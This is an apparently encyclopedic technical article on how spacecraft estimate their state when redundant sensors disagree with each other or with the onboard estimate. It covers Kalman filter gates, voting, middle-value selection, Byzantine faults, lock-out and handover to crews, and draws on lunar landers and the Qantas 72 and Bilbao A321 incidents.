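# Sensor disagreement, uncertainty displays and the return of human control in spacecraft autonomy

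## What the spacecraft measures, what it estimates and what it leaves to people

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to run some or all of its flight without commands from a person. Software aboard the vehicle works out where it is and how it is moving (navigation), computes a path to where it should go (guidance), and fires thrusters or spins wheels to follow that path (control). Dennehy (2023), in *Best Practices for the Design, Development, and Operation*, a NASA collection of lessons from crewed and robotic missions, describes navigation as processing sensor data into a best estimate of position, velocity and attitude (the direction the vehicle points).

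In low Earth orbit, a GPS receiver supplies most of the information a spacecraft needs about its position and velocity. On the way down to the Moon, the software has to estimate them from several instruments that measure different things. If their readings conflict, the software or a person has to decide which to use. The operators (anyone aboard or on the ground who supervises the vehicle and can command it) need to know how far to rely on the result, and sometimes they need to take over.

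### The instruments and their errors

Gyroscopes measure how far the vehicle has turned, and accelerometers measure how much its velocity has changed. Three of each, set at right angles, make up an inertial measurement unit. It needs no view of the outside world, so darkness and glare do not affect it. But it measures only change, so the software has to add up the changes from a known starting point, and the errors add up with them. Accelerometers do not register gravity (they read zero in free fall), so the software has to calculate gravity from a model.

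Even a small bias, or steady offset in a sensor's readings, can cause a large error in a spacecraft's estimated position. NASA's survey of small-spacecraft hardware, which relies on manufacturers' figures, lists a bias stability of 0.15° per hour for good gyroscopes and 3 millionths of Earth gravity for good accelerometers. An uncorrected accelerometer bias of that size puts the estimated position off by about 190 m after one hour and 760 m after two, because the error grows with the square of time. Biases also shift at switch-on and drift afterwards, so the software has to keep estimating them in flight.

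A star tracker does not build up error this way, because it works out the attitude afresh from each picture. It photographs the sky up to several times a second and matches the pattern against a star catalogue. NASA gives 8 arcseconds as the typical error of the best small units, and a gyroscope with a steady error of 0.15° per hour drifts that far in 53 seconds. But a star tracker can stop producing readings. Stray light spoils the picture, thruster exhaust can foul the optics, and the matching fails if the spacecraft rotates faster than about 0.3° per second for cheaper units or about 3° per second for expensive ones. A tumbling spacecraft may therefore get no reading from its most accurate attitude sensor when one is badly needed.

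A sun sensor measures only the direction of the Sun, to within a few degrees for the simplest type, so it can't determine the spacecraft's rotation about the line to the Sun. Still, designers often rely on these sensors to detect faults and recover from them, because the Sun is hard to mistake for anything else. Light reflected from the Earth, the Moon or the spacecraft's own structure can distort the reading. Software can ignore faint light, but this narrows the sensor's field of view.

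An altimeter uses the echo of a laser or radio signal to measure the distance to the ground beneath the vehicle, which may be far above or below the landing site. In April 2023, a lander from the Tokyo company ispace crossed a crater rim on its way down to the Moon. ispace found in the flight data that the measured altitude had risen sharply at a cliff about 3 km high, because the ground beneath the lander had dropped.

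Altimeters also malfunction. In March 2025 the lander Athena, built by the Houston company Intuitive Machines, failed to land upright near the lunar south pole. According to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025), the company blamed noise and distortion in the laser altimeter's signal, difficult terrain and lighting, and the tuning of the lander's crater-recognition system. A sudden jump in measured altitude can therefore mean a broken sensor or a real cliff, and the reading alone is not enough to tell which.

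Carrying a spare of each instrument helps with only some of these problems. *Effective Fault Management Guidelines* (Hogan, 2009), a guide to uncrewed satellites in Earth orbit, gives the example of a solar flare that blinds camera-type attitude sensors. The flare affects every unit at once, so switching to an identical spare does not help, and a vote among identical units may confirm the error. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several redundant units fail together. Hogan's remedy is to switch to a different kind of sensor or accept degraded operation until the flare has passed.

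### From readings to a state estimate

The state estimate is the software's running best guess of position, velocity and attitude, based on sensor readings and a model of motion. Most spacecraft that compute this estimate onboard use some form of Kalman filter, a procedure Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), NASA's handbook on the subject, describes the filter as a cycle of prediction and correction.

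In the prediction step, the software uses the equations of motion to move its last estimate forward in time. The filter usually feeds the inertial unit's measured accelerations directly into the motion model at this point, rather than weighing them against the estimate as it would a star tracker's data. The software can then keep updating the estimate smoothly between readings from other sensors, though the uncertainty grows.

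In the correction, the software calculates what a sensor ought to read if the estimate were right and subtracts that from the actual reading. The difference is the residual. The software then shifts the estimate by a fraction of the residual, called the gain. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the arithmetic is short:

gain = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × residual

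new P = (1 − gain) × P

P is the square of the estimate's standard error, and R is the square of the sensor's. A standard error is the typical size of an error. If errors follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, about two in three are smaller than this. When the two standard errors are equal, the gain is one half and the new estimate falls midway between the old estimate and the sensor reading. When the sensor's standard error is much smaller, the gain approaches one and the new estimate is close to the reading.

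The Apollo command and lunar modules both navigated with Kalman filters. Carpenter and D'Souza write that NASA has never attributed a failure to the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear problems, in dozens of early missions, more than a hundred Shuttle flights and numerous robotic missions.

When the filter is used to tell people how sure the system is, its weak point is the third line of the arithmetic, which computes the uncertainty without using the residual. The filter calculates that uncertainty from the expected errors its designers specified. In Kalman's original linear form, an engineer could compute the whole sequence of uncertainties before launch, without a single measurement. If the designers' assumptions are wrong, the stated uncertainty is wrong too, and nothing in the formula reveals the mistake.

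NASA engineers preparing for the Space Shuttle encountered a version of this problem in the early 1970s. When the estimate was poor and a very precise measurement arrived, the computed uncertainty shrank faster than the true error did. The filter then began to disregard new measurements even where the residuals were large. The engineers fixed this with underweighting, which makes each correction smaller than the formula prescribes so that the computed uncertainty comes down more slowly. Underweighting flew on the Shuttle and later on Artemis I.

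### Faults, and the places where a vehicle can stop

Fault protection is the set of onboard functions that detect, locate and respond to faults. NASA also calls it fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes the usual design at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. A monitor compares a measurement with a preset limit. It may count consecutive violations so that one stray reading does not trigger a response. If the condition persists, the monitor starts a stored response, such as switching to a spare unit.

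Most of these spacecraft have a safe mode for problems that their stored responses cannot diagnose. In safe mode, the spacecraft turns off nonessential equipment, points itself so that it neither overheats nor freezes, and opens a radio link through an antenna that does not need precise aiming. It also abandons its current command sequence and waits for instructions, which gives people time to respond. For the most demanding class of satellite, Hogan recommends a safe mode that can last 60 days in low Earth orbit and 90 days in higher orbits.

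Safe mode is a fail-safe design, meaning that after a fault the system can reach a harmless state but cannot continue its task. A fail-operational system can continue, perhaps with reduced performance. The distinction hardly matters for a probe coasting between planets, which can stop work for a week and lose little, but a lander 3,000 m above the Moon has no harmless state in which to wait. Morgan reports that for critical events such as landing, designers reverse the usual priorities, so the fault response must complete the event before it addresses the spacecraft's general safety.

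Dennehy asks for an abort or a safe haven in every phase of a mission. For a crewed lander in descent, that would normally mean firing an engine to climb back to orbit. An abort is the closest thing such a vehicle has to safe mode, but it means giving up the landing, and the climb still depends on a sound estimate of attitude.

Fault protection can also miss disagreements between sensors. The designers Morgan describes generally assume one fault at a time and do not require protection against design errors. An altimeter that correctly measures a cliff has no fault, and neither does an inertial unit that drifts within its specification, so each can pass all its own health checks while the two differ by hundreds of metres.

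### Distance and the people who can help

Under Morgan's rule, a spacecraft should handle a fault by itself only where the ground cannot practically respond, or cannot respond soon enough. Hogan's guide defines the "time to irreversibility" as the shortest time within which someone or something must respond. People can help only if that time is longer than the communication delay plus the time they need to understand the problem.

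A crew aboard sees the instruments without a communication delay and may be able to look out a window, but still has to notice the problem and understand it.

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to cover the distance of about 384,400 km between the Moon and Earth. A controller on Earth therefore sees the lander as it was 1.3 seconds ago, and a command takes another 1.3 seconds to arrive. A vehicle descending at 30 m/s falls 77 m in that time, even if the controller reacts instantly. This delay is tolerable for a single command such as an abort but awkward for steering. Diagnosing a fault takes longer than the signal delay, and Morgan describes ground teams comparing hundreds of telemetry products with archived data and design information to find a cause.

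At Mars the one-way signal delay ranges from about 3 minutes to about 22, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. If a descent goes wrong with 80 seconds left, the lander is on the surface before the first sign of trouble reaches Earth. Signals from the Cassini probe at Saturn took well over an hour, and Morgan notes that a valve stuck open could have raised the tank pressure to a catastrophic level before the first warning arrived. People contribute to such missions beforehand, through the limits and responses they load into the software. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, points out that Mars rovers also find their own way around obstacles because of the delay.

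Spacecraft control ranges from a person flying by hand to a machine flying alone. Under manual control, a person steers with continuous inputs, though software may still keep the vehicle steady. With more automation, the software proposes an action and waits for approval. With still more, it announces the action and pauses so that a person can stop it, a delay that Hogan calls a time-out, or it acts at once and leaves the person an override, a command that cancels or replaces what the software did. Under full automation, nobody intervenes. According to NASA's survey, Remora, a mission launched in December 2025, brought two orbiting vehicles together fully automatically with a single camera. One spacecraft can combine several of these arrangements, such as automatic attitude control and an abort that only the crew may command. Designers have to settle such rules on manual control long before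 the flight.

### The example lander

In a hypothetical case, a crewed lunar lander is descending straight down at a steady 30 m/s. Its altimeter and its state estimate give different heights, and nobody yet knows which is right.

| Source | Height | Standard error | Time to the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 3,000 m | 10 m | 100 s |
| State estimate | 2,400 m | 100 m | 80 s |

The estimate may have drifted, or the altimeter may be registering false echoes. Both could also be correct if the altimeter is measuring height above the floor of a crater 600 m deep and the estimate gives height above the surrounding plain.

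A plain Kalman correction would treat the 600 m difference as ordinary noise. With P = 100² = 10,000 and R = 10² = 100, the gain is 0.99, and the new estimate is 2,994 m with a standard error of 10 m. The standard error would be the same if the two sources differed by only 6 m. To guard against wild readings, filter designers usually add a gate, which discards any measurement whose residual exceeds a set limit. If the gate rejects the altimeter reading here, the estimate stays at 2,400 m, give or take 100 m. Whether the filter accepts or rejects the reading, the crew would see one height with a modest margin and no sign that the two sources differ by 600 m.

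Suppose instead that the software gave each source an even chance of being right. The average height would be 2,700 m, with a standard error of about 308 m. The average is of little use, since neither source gives that height, but the standard error reflects much more accurately what anyone aboard knows. An unresolved disagreement should lower the stated confidence in this way, and confidence that low should lead to either a safe response, here an abort, or a handover, in which the system passes control to a person.

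Both need time, and so does trying to find out which source is right. If the software spends 30 seconds on further checks, the crew has 70 seconds left if the altimeter is right, or 50 if the estimate is right.

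## When redundant sensors disagree with each other

The crew of the example lander has two height readings that differ by 600 m and cannot tell which is right. Carrying more altimeters could help, but how much each extra one helps depends on how many the lander already has and whether a single cause can make several of them wrong at once.

### What each added unit buys

A single altimeter has only its built-in tests, which catch a dead circuit or an impossible reading but miss a wrong height that is plausible. With a second altimeter, the software can compare the two readings and detect a fault, but it can't tell which unit is wrong. With a third, it usually can, because the two good units agree and the bad one differs from both.

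Once the software drops the faulty altimeter, two remain, so it could detect another fault but not tell which altimeter had failed. With a fourth altimeter, it could locate a second fault too. Marcus, Zanetti and Getchius note in *Attitude Estimation and Optimal Relative Orientation of Redundant Inertial Measurement Units* that navigation systems for crewed spacecraft typically have to tolerate two faults.

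Software can also cope with a fault without locating it. In *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, Siewiorek and Narasimhan call this masking, in which the faulty sensor stays connected but the good readings outweigh its bad one.

### Comparison, voting and the middle value

Suppose the lander has three altimeters, each with a standard error of 10 m, and they read 3,000, 2,990 and 2,400 m.

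Subtracting the readings in each pair gives differences of 10, 590 and 600 m. Healthy altimeters each have a typical error of 10 m, so two of them typically differ by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 m. A designer might set the threshold at three times that, 42 m. The first pair would then pass and the other two would fail.

The software then uses majority voting to find the unit that the failed pairs share. This is the third altimeter, so the software drops it and averages the others to get a height of 2,995 m.

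Middle-value selection is simpler. The software sorts the three readings and uses the middle one, 2,990 m. This method needs no threshold and does not have to identify the failed unit. One bad reading, however extreme, cannot push the result outside the range of the two good ones. A plain average would give 2,797 m, about 200 m from the nearest reading.

According to Marcus and colleagues, the Space Shuttle combined the two ideas, using the middle value to avoid a faulty inertial unit even when the discrepancy was small, and a threshold to remove units with larger errors. A faulty unit left in the set can distort the middle value if a second unit fails. If the altimeter reading 2,400 m stays in and another fails at 2,300 m, the middle value becomes the faulty 2,400 m.

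A threshold alone would raise too many false alarms. If errors are normally distributed, two healthy altimeters differ by more than 42 m in about one comparison in 370. Ten comparisons a second would therefore produce two or three false alarms per pair in a 100-second descent. To prevent this, designers require the difference to persist. The odds of three false alarms in a row are about one in 50 million if each error is independent of the last. Real errors often last longer than a tenth of a second, which makes consecutive false alarms more likely than that. Orion, NASA's crewed capsule, declares a gyroscope fault only when two units differ for long enough.

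Waiting costs height, 30 m for every second in this descent. Raising the threshold instead would let larger errors through.

### Gyroscopes that check one another at an angle

Altimeters that all point downwards measure the same thing, so they can check one another. Three gyroscopes at right angles cannot, because each measures rotation about a different axis. Two gyroscopes per axis, six in total, are enough to detect a fault, but locating it takes three per axis, or nine in total. Tilting the gyroscopes relative to these axes makes it possible to detect and locate faults with fewer of them.

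A fourth gyroscope can check three others mounted on perpendicular axes if it sits on the diagonal, at an equal angle to each. It should read their sum divided by √3. If the vehicle turns at 1, 2 and 3° per second about its three axes, the diagonal gyroscope reads 3.46° per second. If the second gyroscope wrongly reads 2.5, the first three readings predict 3.75 on the diagonal, and the mismatch of 0.29 reveals a fault. This check cannot show which of the four is wrong, but a fifth gyroscope at a suitable angle adds a second check, and the pattern of the two mismatches can identify the faulty one.

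Marcus and colleagues calculated the best angles for mounting redundant gyroscopes. A single extra gyroscope works best along the diagonal between the other three axes. Crewed vehicles usually carry complete boxes of three, and two boxes mounted parallel can detect a single fault but can't show which gyroscope failed. Once a gyroscope in one box has failed, no other gyroscope can check its partner in the other box. In the best arrangement of two boxes, every gyroscope in one measures a third or two thirds of any rotation about each axis of the other. Even if two gyroscopes in the second box fail, the last one can still check all three in the first.

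The drawback is that the software has to know the mounting angles precisely, or a slight misalignment will look like a fault. A cruder check compares only the total rotation rate that each box measures, which doesn't depend on which way the boxes point. This check needs three boxes to identify the faulty one.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 ft off Western Australia twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three air data units had been sending brief false readings, and a filter designed to stop them let some through.

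The false readings that mattered were of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers lower the nose to prevent that. Three vanes measured the angle, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right.

For most quantities the computers used the middle value. Airbus avoided this for angle of attack because, when the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. An earlier version of the software had already rejected a good vane like this on a test flight in December 1991. Airbus redesigned it, and the new version worked as follows:

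1. The computers normally used the average of vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right. They compared all three vanes 25 times a second.
2. If vane 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a vane stayed out of line for more than 1 second, they rejected its air data unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they used the next average of vanes 1 and 2 without first checking it for a spike.

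On flight 72, a first spike started the hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present when the hold ended. Vane 1 then appeared to read 50.6° and vane 2 read 2.3°, which averaged about 26°. The computers moved the elevators 10° nose-down, and the captain's pull on the stick had no effect for about two seconds.

The middle value would have been close to 2.3°, so the simpler method would have ignored the spike. Airbus had a sound reason for replacing that method, but the new one protected against one fault and left the aircraft vulnerable to another. ATSB knew of no other such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for oscillating readings. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) concludes that wrong data from any single unit no longer affects the calculation.

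The case also bears on whether a system should readmit a unit it has rejected. Haberberger and DeMars (2016), in *Spacecraft Navigation Using a Robust Multi-Sensor Fault Detection Scheme*, simulated a spacecraft that drops a failing inertial unit and uses it again once its readings recover. This avoids permanently losing a unit to a temporary disturbance. But the angle-of-attack data on flight 72 was correct between spikes, so a lenient rule could have repeatedly readmitted the faulty unit. The same unit had failed in this way in 2006, passed ground tests and returned to service.

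### Byzantine faults

The spikes on flight 72 also made healthy computers appear faulty. Each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel, which sampled the air data at slightly different times, so they registered the spikes differently and calculated different elevator positions. The aircraft's fault protection treated the mismatch as a computer fault and took elevator control away from two computers in turn.

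A Byzantine fault is a more general form of this problem, in which one unit gives different computers different information. A weak electrical signal can cause such a fault if one receiver reads it as a 1 and another reads it as a 0. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named the problem in 1982 with a story about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

Suppose three computers on a lander vote on whether to abort. Computer A votes to land, B votes to abort, and C, which is faulty, sends "land" to A and "abort" to B. A counts two votes to one for landing, while B counts two to one for aborting. They cannot resolve the disagreement by exchanging the votes they received. If B reports that C sent "abort", A cannot tell whether B or C is at fault, because A received "land" from C.

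A fourth computer, D, resolves the deadlock. A, B and D each pass on what they received from C, so all three have the same set of reports, perhaps "land", "abort" and "abort". They take the majority and record the same vote for C. If D is the faulty one instead, A and B each still have two correct reports of C's vote and only one false report. The computers repeat the exchange for every vote, so the healthy ones reach the same total.

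Tolerating one Byzantine fault takes four participants and an extra round of messages, and tolerating *f* faults takes 3*f* + 1 participants. Three participants are enough for one fault if every message carries a signature that a faulty computer cannot forge.

The danger is greatest for yes-or-no decisions. With heights, taking the middle value limits the effect of a faulty sensor. If two altimeters correctly read 3,000 and 2,990 m and the third sends a different number to each computer, each computer still picks a height between 2,990 and 3,000 m.

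### Two faulty altimeters against a good one

Voting works only while the working sensors outnumber those that are wrong in the same way. If a lander is at 3,000 m and its three altimeters read 3,000, 2,405 and 2,400 m because two of them share a fault, voting will reject the correct reading.

| Readings | Average of all three | Middle value | Average after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000, 2,990, 2,400 m | 2,797 m | 2,990 m | 2,995 m |
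| 3,000, 2,405, 2,400 m | 2,602 m | 2,405 m | about 2,403 m |

In both rows, the software receives two readings that are close together and one that is far off. In the second row, it discards the only correct altimeter, and the remaining two agree to within 5 m. It then calculates that the lander will reach the ground in 80 seconds instead of 100. If the error persists, the lander will finish braking about 600 m too high, with less fuel left to get down.

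The chance that two of three altimeters fail depends on how independent their failures are. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing during the descent and failures are independent, the chance of losing two is about 3 × 0.001², or 0.000003, because there are three possible pairs. If 5 percent of failures instead come from a cause that affects all the units, the chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, which is about 17 times as high.

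Even this understates the problem, because two altimeters that fail from the same cause are more likely to agree, while two that fail separately will probably show different wrong heights, which the comparison can reveal. Halving the failure rate cuts independent double failures to a quarter but shared ones only to a half, so better altimeters help less than one might expect. At the original failure rate, the designer would have to cut the shared portion from 5 percent to 0.3 percent to make the two kinds of double failure equally likely.

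Airbus engineers put the probability of two air data units on an A330 or A340 giving wrong angle-of-attack readings at the same time below one in a billion per flight hour, the ATSB reports. They based this on failure analyses from the units' manufacturers. Weather and maintenance can undermine such an estimate. Before an A320 crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, two of its angle-of-attack vanes had stopped moving in flight. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they stuck because water had entered them during a rinse three days earlier and frozen. Ice also blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

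### Frozen vanes near Bilbao

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in rain with 109 people aboard. According to an interim report by the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack vanes froze at about 4.5° some eight minutes into the climb. That angle was normal for that stage of the flight, so nothing looked wrong.

The A321's computers compared all three vanes but used only the first two in their calculations, as long as neither had been rejected. The angle at which the computers would push the nose down decreased as the aircraft sped up. By 08:03 it had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the stall protection took effect at once. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 ft per minute. The captain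 then pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 ft.

About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected the third vane's unit, the only good one. They measured how far each vane's reading was from the mean of all three. When two vanes agree, the mean lies closer to them, so the third deviates twice as far as either. The A321 made this error despite having three vanes to compare, whereas the automatic trim on the original Boeing 737 MAX relied on one vane at a time. Middle-value selection would also have failed, because it would have picked one of the frozen readings.

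The crew held the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook, although the European aviation safety regulator had issued one for blocked vanes on this family of aircraft two years earlier (EASA, 2012). At the suggestion of technicians on the ground, they switched off unit 3, which was working correctly. This made no difference, so they switched it on again. The technicians then looked at the three angles and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2. The flight controls changed to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft handled normally again.

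A month later, Airbus warned that even full back stick might not stop such a dive, and told crews to switch off two of the three units, because without enough air data the computers can no longer push the nose down. Airbus sent similar instructions to A330 and A340 operators, so the repair after flight 72 had not removed the risk from vanes that freeze at the same time. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation required airlines to replace certain vanes on the A320 family and test the heating of others.

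The flight recorder showed that vane 1 had read exactly 4.2° since 07:56 and vane 2 exactly 4.6° since 07:57, a clue that comparing the vanes could not reveal. A working vane moves with the airflow, so a check for unchanging readings could have caught both while the good vane was still in use.

### Sensors of a different kind

A more general defence is to add an instrument that works on a different principle. Siewiorek and Narasimhan describe spacecraft that check their precise attitude sensors against less precise measurements from instruments meant mainly for other purposes. The ATSB suggests that comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch might have prevented or lessened the dive on flight 72.

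Suppose the lander also has a camera that estimates height from the apparent size of craters, with a standard error of 100 m. In the second altimeter case, the camera reads 2,950 m, which is 50 m from the good altimeter and about 550 m from the faulty pair. The instruments are split two against two, but the evidence favours 3,000 m because two different kinds of instrument support it. A fault in the altimeter design could explain the low pair, but not the camera's agreement with the high reading.

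The camera is too imprecise to catch smaller altimeter faults. A threshold of three standard errors would be about 300 m, so a 200 m fault shared by the altimeters would go undetected. Dust could also blind the camera and scatter the altimeters' signals at the same time. Different hardware does not guarantee independent failures, and neither does separately written software. Separate teams programmed the A330's command and monitoring channels, but they worked from the same specification, and both channels used the flawed 1.2-second hold.

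Each new kind of instrument needs its own mounting, power, software, calibration and error model, and engineers must test how it works alongside the others. It also creates more chances for healthy instruments to disagree. Dennehy warns that complexity and reliability are "in direct opposition" and advises engineers to add only what the mission needs.

If the lander has room for only three instruments, two altimeters and a camera may be a better choice than three altimeters. The mixed set is worse at locating small faults, but if a shared fault puts both altimeters off by 600 m, the camera's estimate will differ from theirs. The software may be unable to determine which is right, but the crew will see the disagreement and can abort. With three altimeters of the same design, a shared fault may give no warning.

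The lander already has a different kind of source, its state estimate, which puts the height at 2,400 m. This estimate agrees with the outvoted altimeter in the first case and with the faulty pair in the second. However, if the filter has been correcting the estimate with readings from those same altimeters, the agreement is very weak evidence that they are right.

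## When a sensor disagrees with the spacecraft's own estimate

Suppose the crew of the example lander has just switched on the altimeter. The state estimate puts the altitude at 2,400 m, give or take 100 m, based so far only on the inertial unit and a model of the Moon's gravity. The first altimeter reading is 3,000 m, give or take 10 m, and the software has to decide whether to use it.

### How large a residual is too large

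Before the Kalman filter uses a new reading to correct its prediction, the software usually tests whether the reading differs from the prediction by more than ordinary errors would explain.

The estimate and the altimeter both have errors, so the residual is rarely zero even when nothing is wrong. If those errors are independent, the residual's expected variance (the square of its typical size) is the sum of the two variances:

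expected variance = P + R = 100² + 10² = 10,100 m²

The software divides the squared residual by this figure:

score = 600² / 10,100 = 35.6

When the altimeter is healthy and the stated standard errors are correct, the score averages 1. A gate of 9 discards any reading whose residual exceeds about 300 m, three times its typical size. The 3,000 m reading fails by a wide margin. Ordinary noise would produce a score this high about once in 400 million readings, so at least one of the software's assumptions is almost certainly wrong.

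A false echo, a drifted estimate and a deep crater would all produce the same residual, so the score cannot distinguish between them. By discarding the reading, the software in effect treats the altimeter as the source of the error.

A gate is still useful. Carpenter and D'Souza explain that the extended Kalman filter replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations, which hold only for small corrections. A large residual can therefore make the estimate worse even when the sensor is working correctly. If the altimeter is wrong, accepting its reading would pull the estimate to about 2,994 m, almost 600 m from the true altitude.

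No formula determines where to set the gate. *Tuning and Robustness Analysis for the Orion Absolute Navigation System* (Holt, Zanetti and D'Souza, 2013) treats it as a setting to tune over many simulated flights with randomly varied errors. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification For Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (Gupta, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) notes that several published methods for detecting false data leave the choice of threshold open.

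### Lock-out

After the software discards the reading, it continues the estimate using inertial data alone, and the estimate's standard error grows. If the residual stays at 600 m, the software accepts the sensor's readings again when the residual's expected variance reaches 600²/9, or 40,000 m². The estimate's standard error is then about 200 m.

How long that takes depends mainly on how well the software knows the lander's speed. If the standard error in speed is 1 m/s and is independent of the error in height, it takes 173 seconds, but the lander reaches the surface within 100 seconds. If the standard error is 3 m/s, it takes 58 seconds, and the lander falls about 1,700 m in that time.

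An overconfident estimate makes this worse. Suppose the software puts the estimate's standard error at 20 m when the true figure is 100 m. The gate then discards any reading more than 67 m from the estimate, and a reading from a healthy altimeter has about an even chance of being rejected. If one reading is rejected, the next probably will be too, because nothing has corrected the estimate in between. In this state, called lock-out, the software keeps rejecting the readings that would correct its estimate. Rejections of this kind preceded the loss of the lander that ispace flew in 2023 and of the Japanese satellite Hitomi in 2016.

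A spacecraft's estimate can be overconfident when the readings behind it share an error. If 100 altimeter readings each have an independent error of 10 m, their average has a standard error of 1 m. But if the altimeter smooths its own output, neighbouring readings share some of their error, and the standard error of the average may be much closer to 10 m. Carpenter and D'Souza warn that manufacturers increasingly build such processing into their sensors, and that feeding the output of one filter into another can make the second diverge.

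One defence is a "consider" filter, which includes the uncertainty of something like a fixed sensor offset without trying to estimate the offset itself. Repeated readings therefore cannot average that uncertainty away. *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems* (Low, Bell and D'Amico, 2025) uses a filter of this type for spacecraft flying in formation.

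The order in which the software processes readings can determine which sensor it locks out. Suppose the estimate is 2,700 m with a standard error of 300 m, the altimeter reads 3,000 m, and a camera with a standard error of 100 m gives 2,450 m. If the software processes the altimeter reading first, the estimate moves to about 3,000 m and the camera reading then fails the gate with a score of 30. If it processes the camera reading first, the estimate moves to 2,475 m and the altimeter reading fails with the same score.

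Carpenter and D'Souza recommend processing all the readings from one moment before changing the estimate. Both readings would then pass a test against the original estimate of 2,700 m. The software would still have to compare them with each other to find that they are 550 m apart.

### Reopening the gate

A limit on consecutive rejections is a simple protection against lock-out. With ten readings a second and a limit of 20, the software would accept the altimeter's readings after 2 seconds, or 60 m of descent. But it would also accept readings from an altimeter stuck 600 m too high. The count shows whether a conflict is brief or lasting, and a lasting conflict can come from a drifted estimate, a crater or a broken altimeter.

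Another remedy is to inflate one of the variances. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends a command that resets the filter's uncertainty without changing the estimate. If the crew reset the standard error to 300 m, the altimeter's score would drop to 4.0, the reading would pass, and the estimate would jump to 2,999 m.

Raising the altimeter's standard error to 175 m instead would also let the reading pass, with a score of 8.9. But the estimate would then move only to about 2,550 m, give or take 87 m, a value neither source supports. NASA found that similarly adjusting a sensor's assumed noise was less effective than other ways of underweighting measurements, and advises against it unless the others are infeasible.

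Both adjustments reopen the gate, but the first makes the software rely on the altimeter, while the second mostly preserves the old estimate. The designer still has to decide which source to trust less.

Operators can decide for themselves whether to accept a sensor's readings if the software lets them. Carpenter and D'Souza describe a three-way setting for each type of measurement: apply the gate as usual, reject every reading, or accept every reading whatever its score. The Shuttle and Orion both had such a setting, but it helps only if someone works out in time which source is wrong.

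### Averages and parallel filters

A gate that tests one reading at a time misses small, lasting errors, but averaging the scores can reveal them. Over 20 independent readings, a healthy sensor's average score exceeds 2.1 about as rarely as a single score exceeds 9. The average can therefore expose a steady offset only slightly larger than the residual's typical size, while a test of a single reading would need an offset three times the typical size.

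*Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (Chidambaram, Hylbert and Silva, 2025) compared a single-reading gate with a moving average on a simulated satellite with gyroscopes, a star tracker and a magnetometer. The gate caught a 0.3-second spike but performed poorly on a 10-second fault, which the moving average detected.

They also tested each sensor separately. A test of all 11 measured values together missed a false gyroscope reading of 0.75 radians per second, about five times the satellite's initial rotation rate, but caught one of 1 radian per second. A test of the three gyroscope values alone caught the smaller spike. The rejection threshold was 19.7 for the combined test, which has to allow for noise in all 11 values, and 7.8 for the gyroscope test. Both thresholds would reject one healthy set of readings in 20, which is a high false-alarm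 rate to accept for that sensitivity.

The results also depended on the type of filter. Chidambaram and colleagues tested an extended Kalman filter, an unscented Kalman filter (which follows a set of sample points through the equations instead of using straight-line approximations) and a particle filter (which carries many weighted guesses). The extended filter was best at removing spikes. The unscented filter missed small spikes because it calculated a larger expected variance, which lowered the score. For the 10-second fault, the order reversed and the particle filter did best. These rankings are tentative because the study shows example runs but gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

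All these tests rely on the residual staying large while the fault lasts. But it often shrinks, because the filter adjusts other parts of its estimate to fit the bad readings. Running several filters in parallel can avoid this problem.

One approach is to run several filters that each omit a different sensor. If a lander has an altimeter, a camera and a radar, and the altimeter fails, it corrupts both filters that use it. Only one filter is still healthy, so the software should look for the filter whose sensors agree with one another rather than take a vote among the filters.

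In a federated filter, each local filter uses one main sensor and a master filter combines their estimates, so a fault initially affects only one local filter. Having several filters aboard does not by itself provide this protection. *Extended Kalman Filter Performance on the Artemis-1 Mission* (Sullivan and D'Souza, 2023) reports that Orion carried four filters, but they divided the work by flight phase and by the quantities they estimated.

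In *Fault Tolerance in CubeSat Attitude Determination*, Jeuken (2026) tested four ways of detecting faults in a federated filter. One was the residual test, and another measured how far each local estimate was from the master's, relative to their uncertainties. The other two used machine learning. An isolation forest flagged data that were easy to separate from the rest, and a neural network predicted the next values from the last 50 and raised an alarm when its prediction was poor. The simulations covered three faults (a star tracker stuck on one reading, a magnetometer that read zero and a Sun sensor that lost one axis) in four situations, including tumbling and safe mode.

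| Method | Accuracy (F1 score) | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual test | 0.33 | 55.0 s |
| Distance from the master estimate | 0.73 | 23.1 s |
| Isolation forest | 0.69 | 41.1 s |
| Neural network | 0.81 | 7.3 s |

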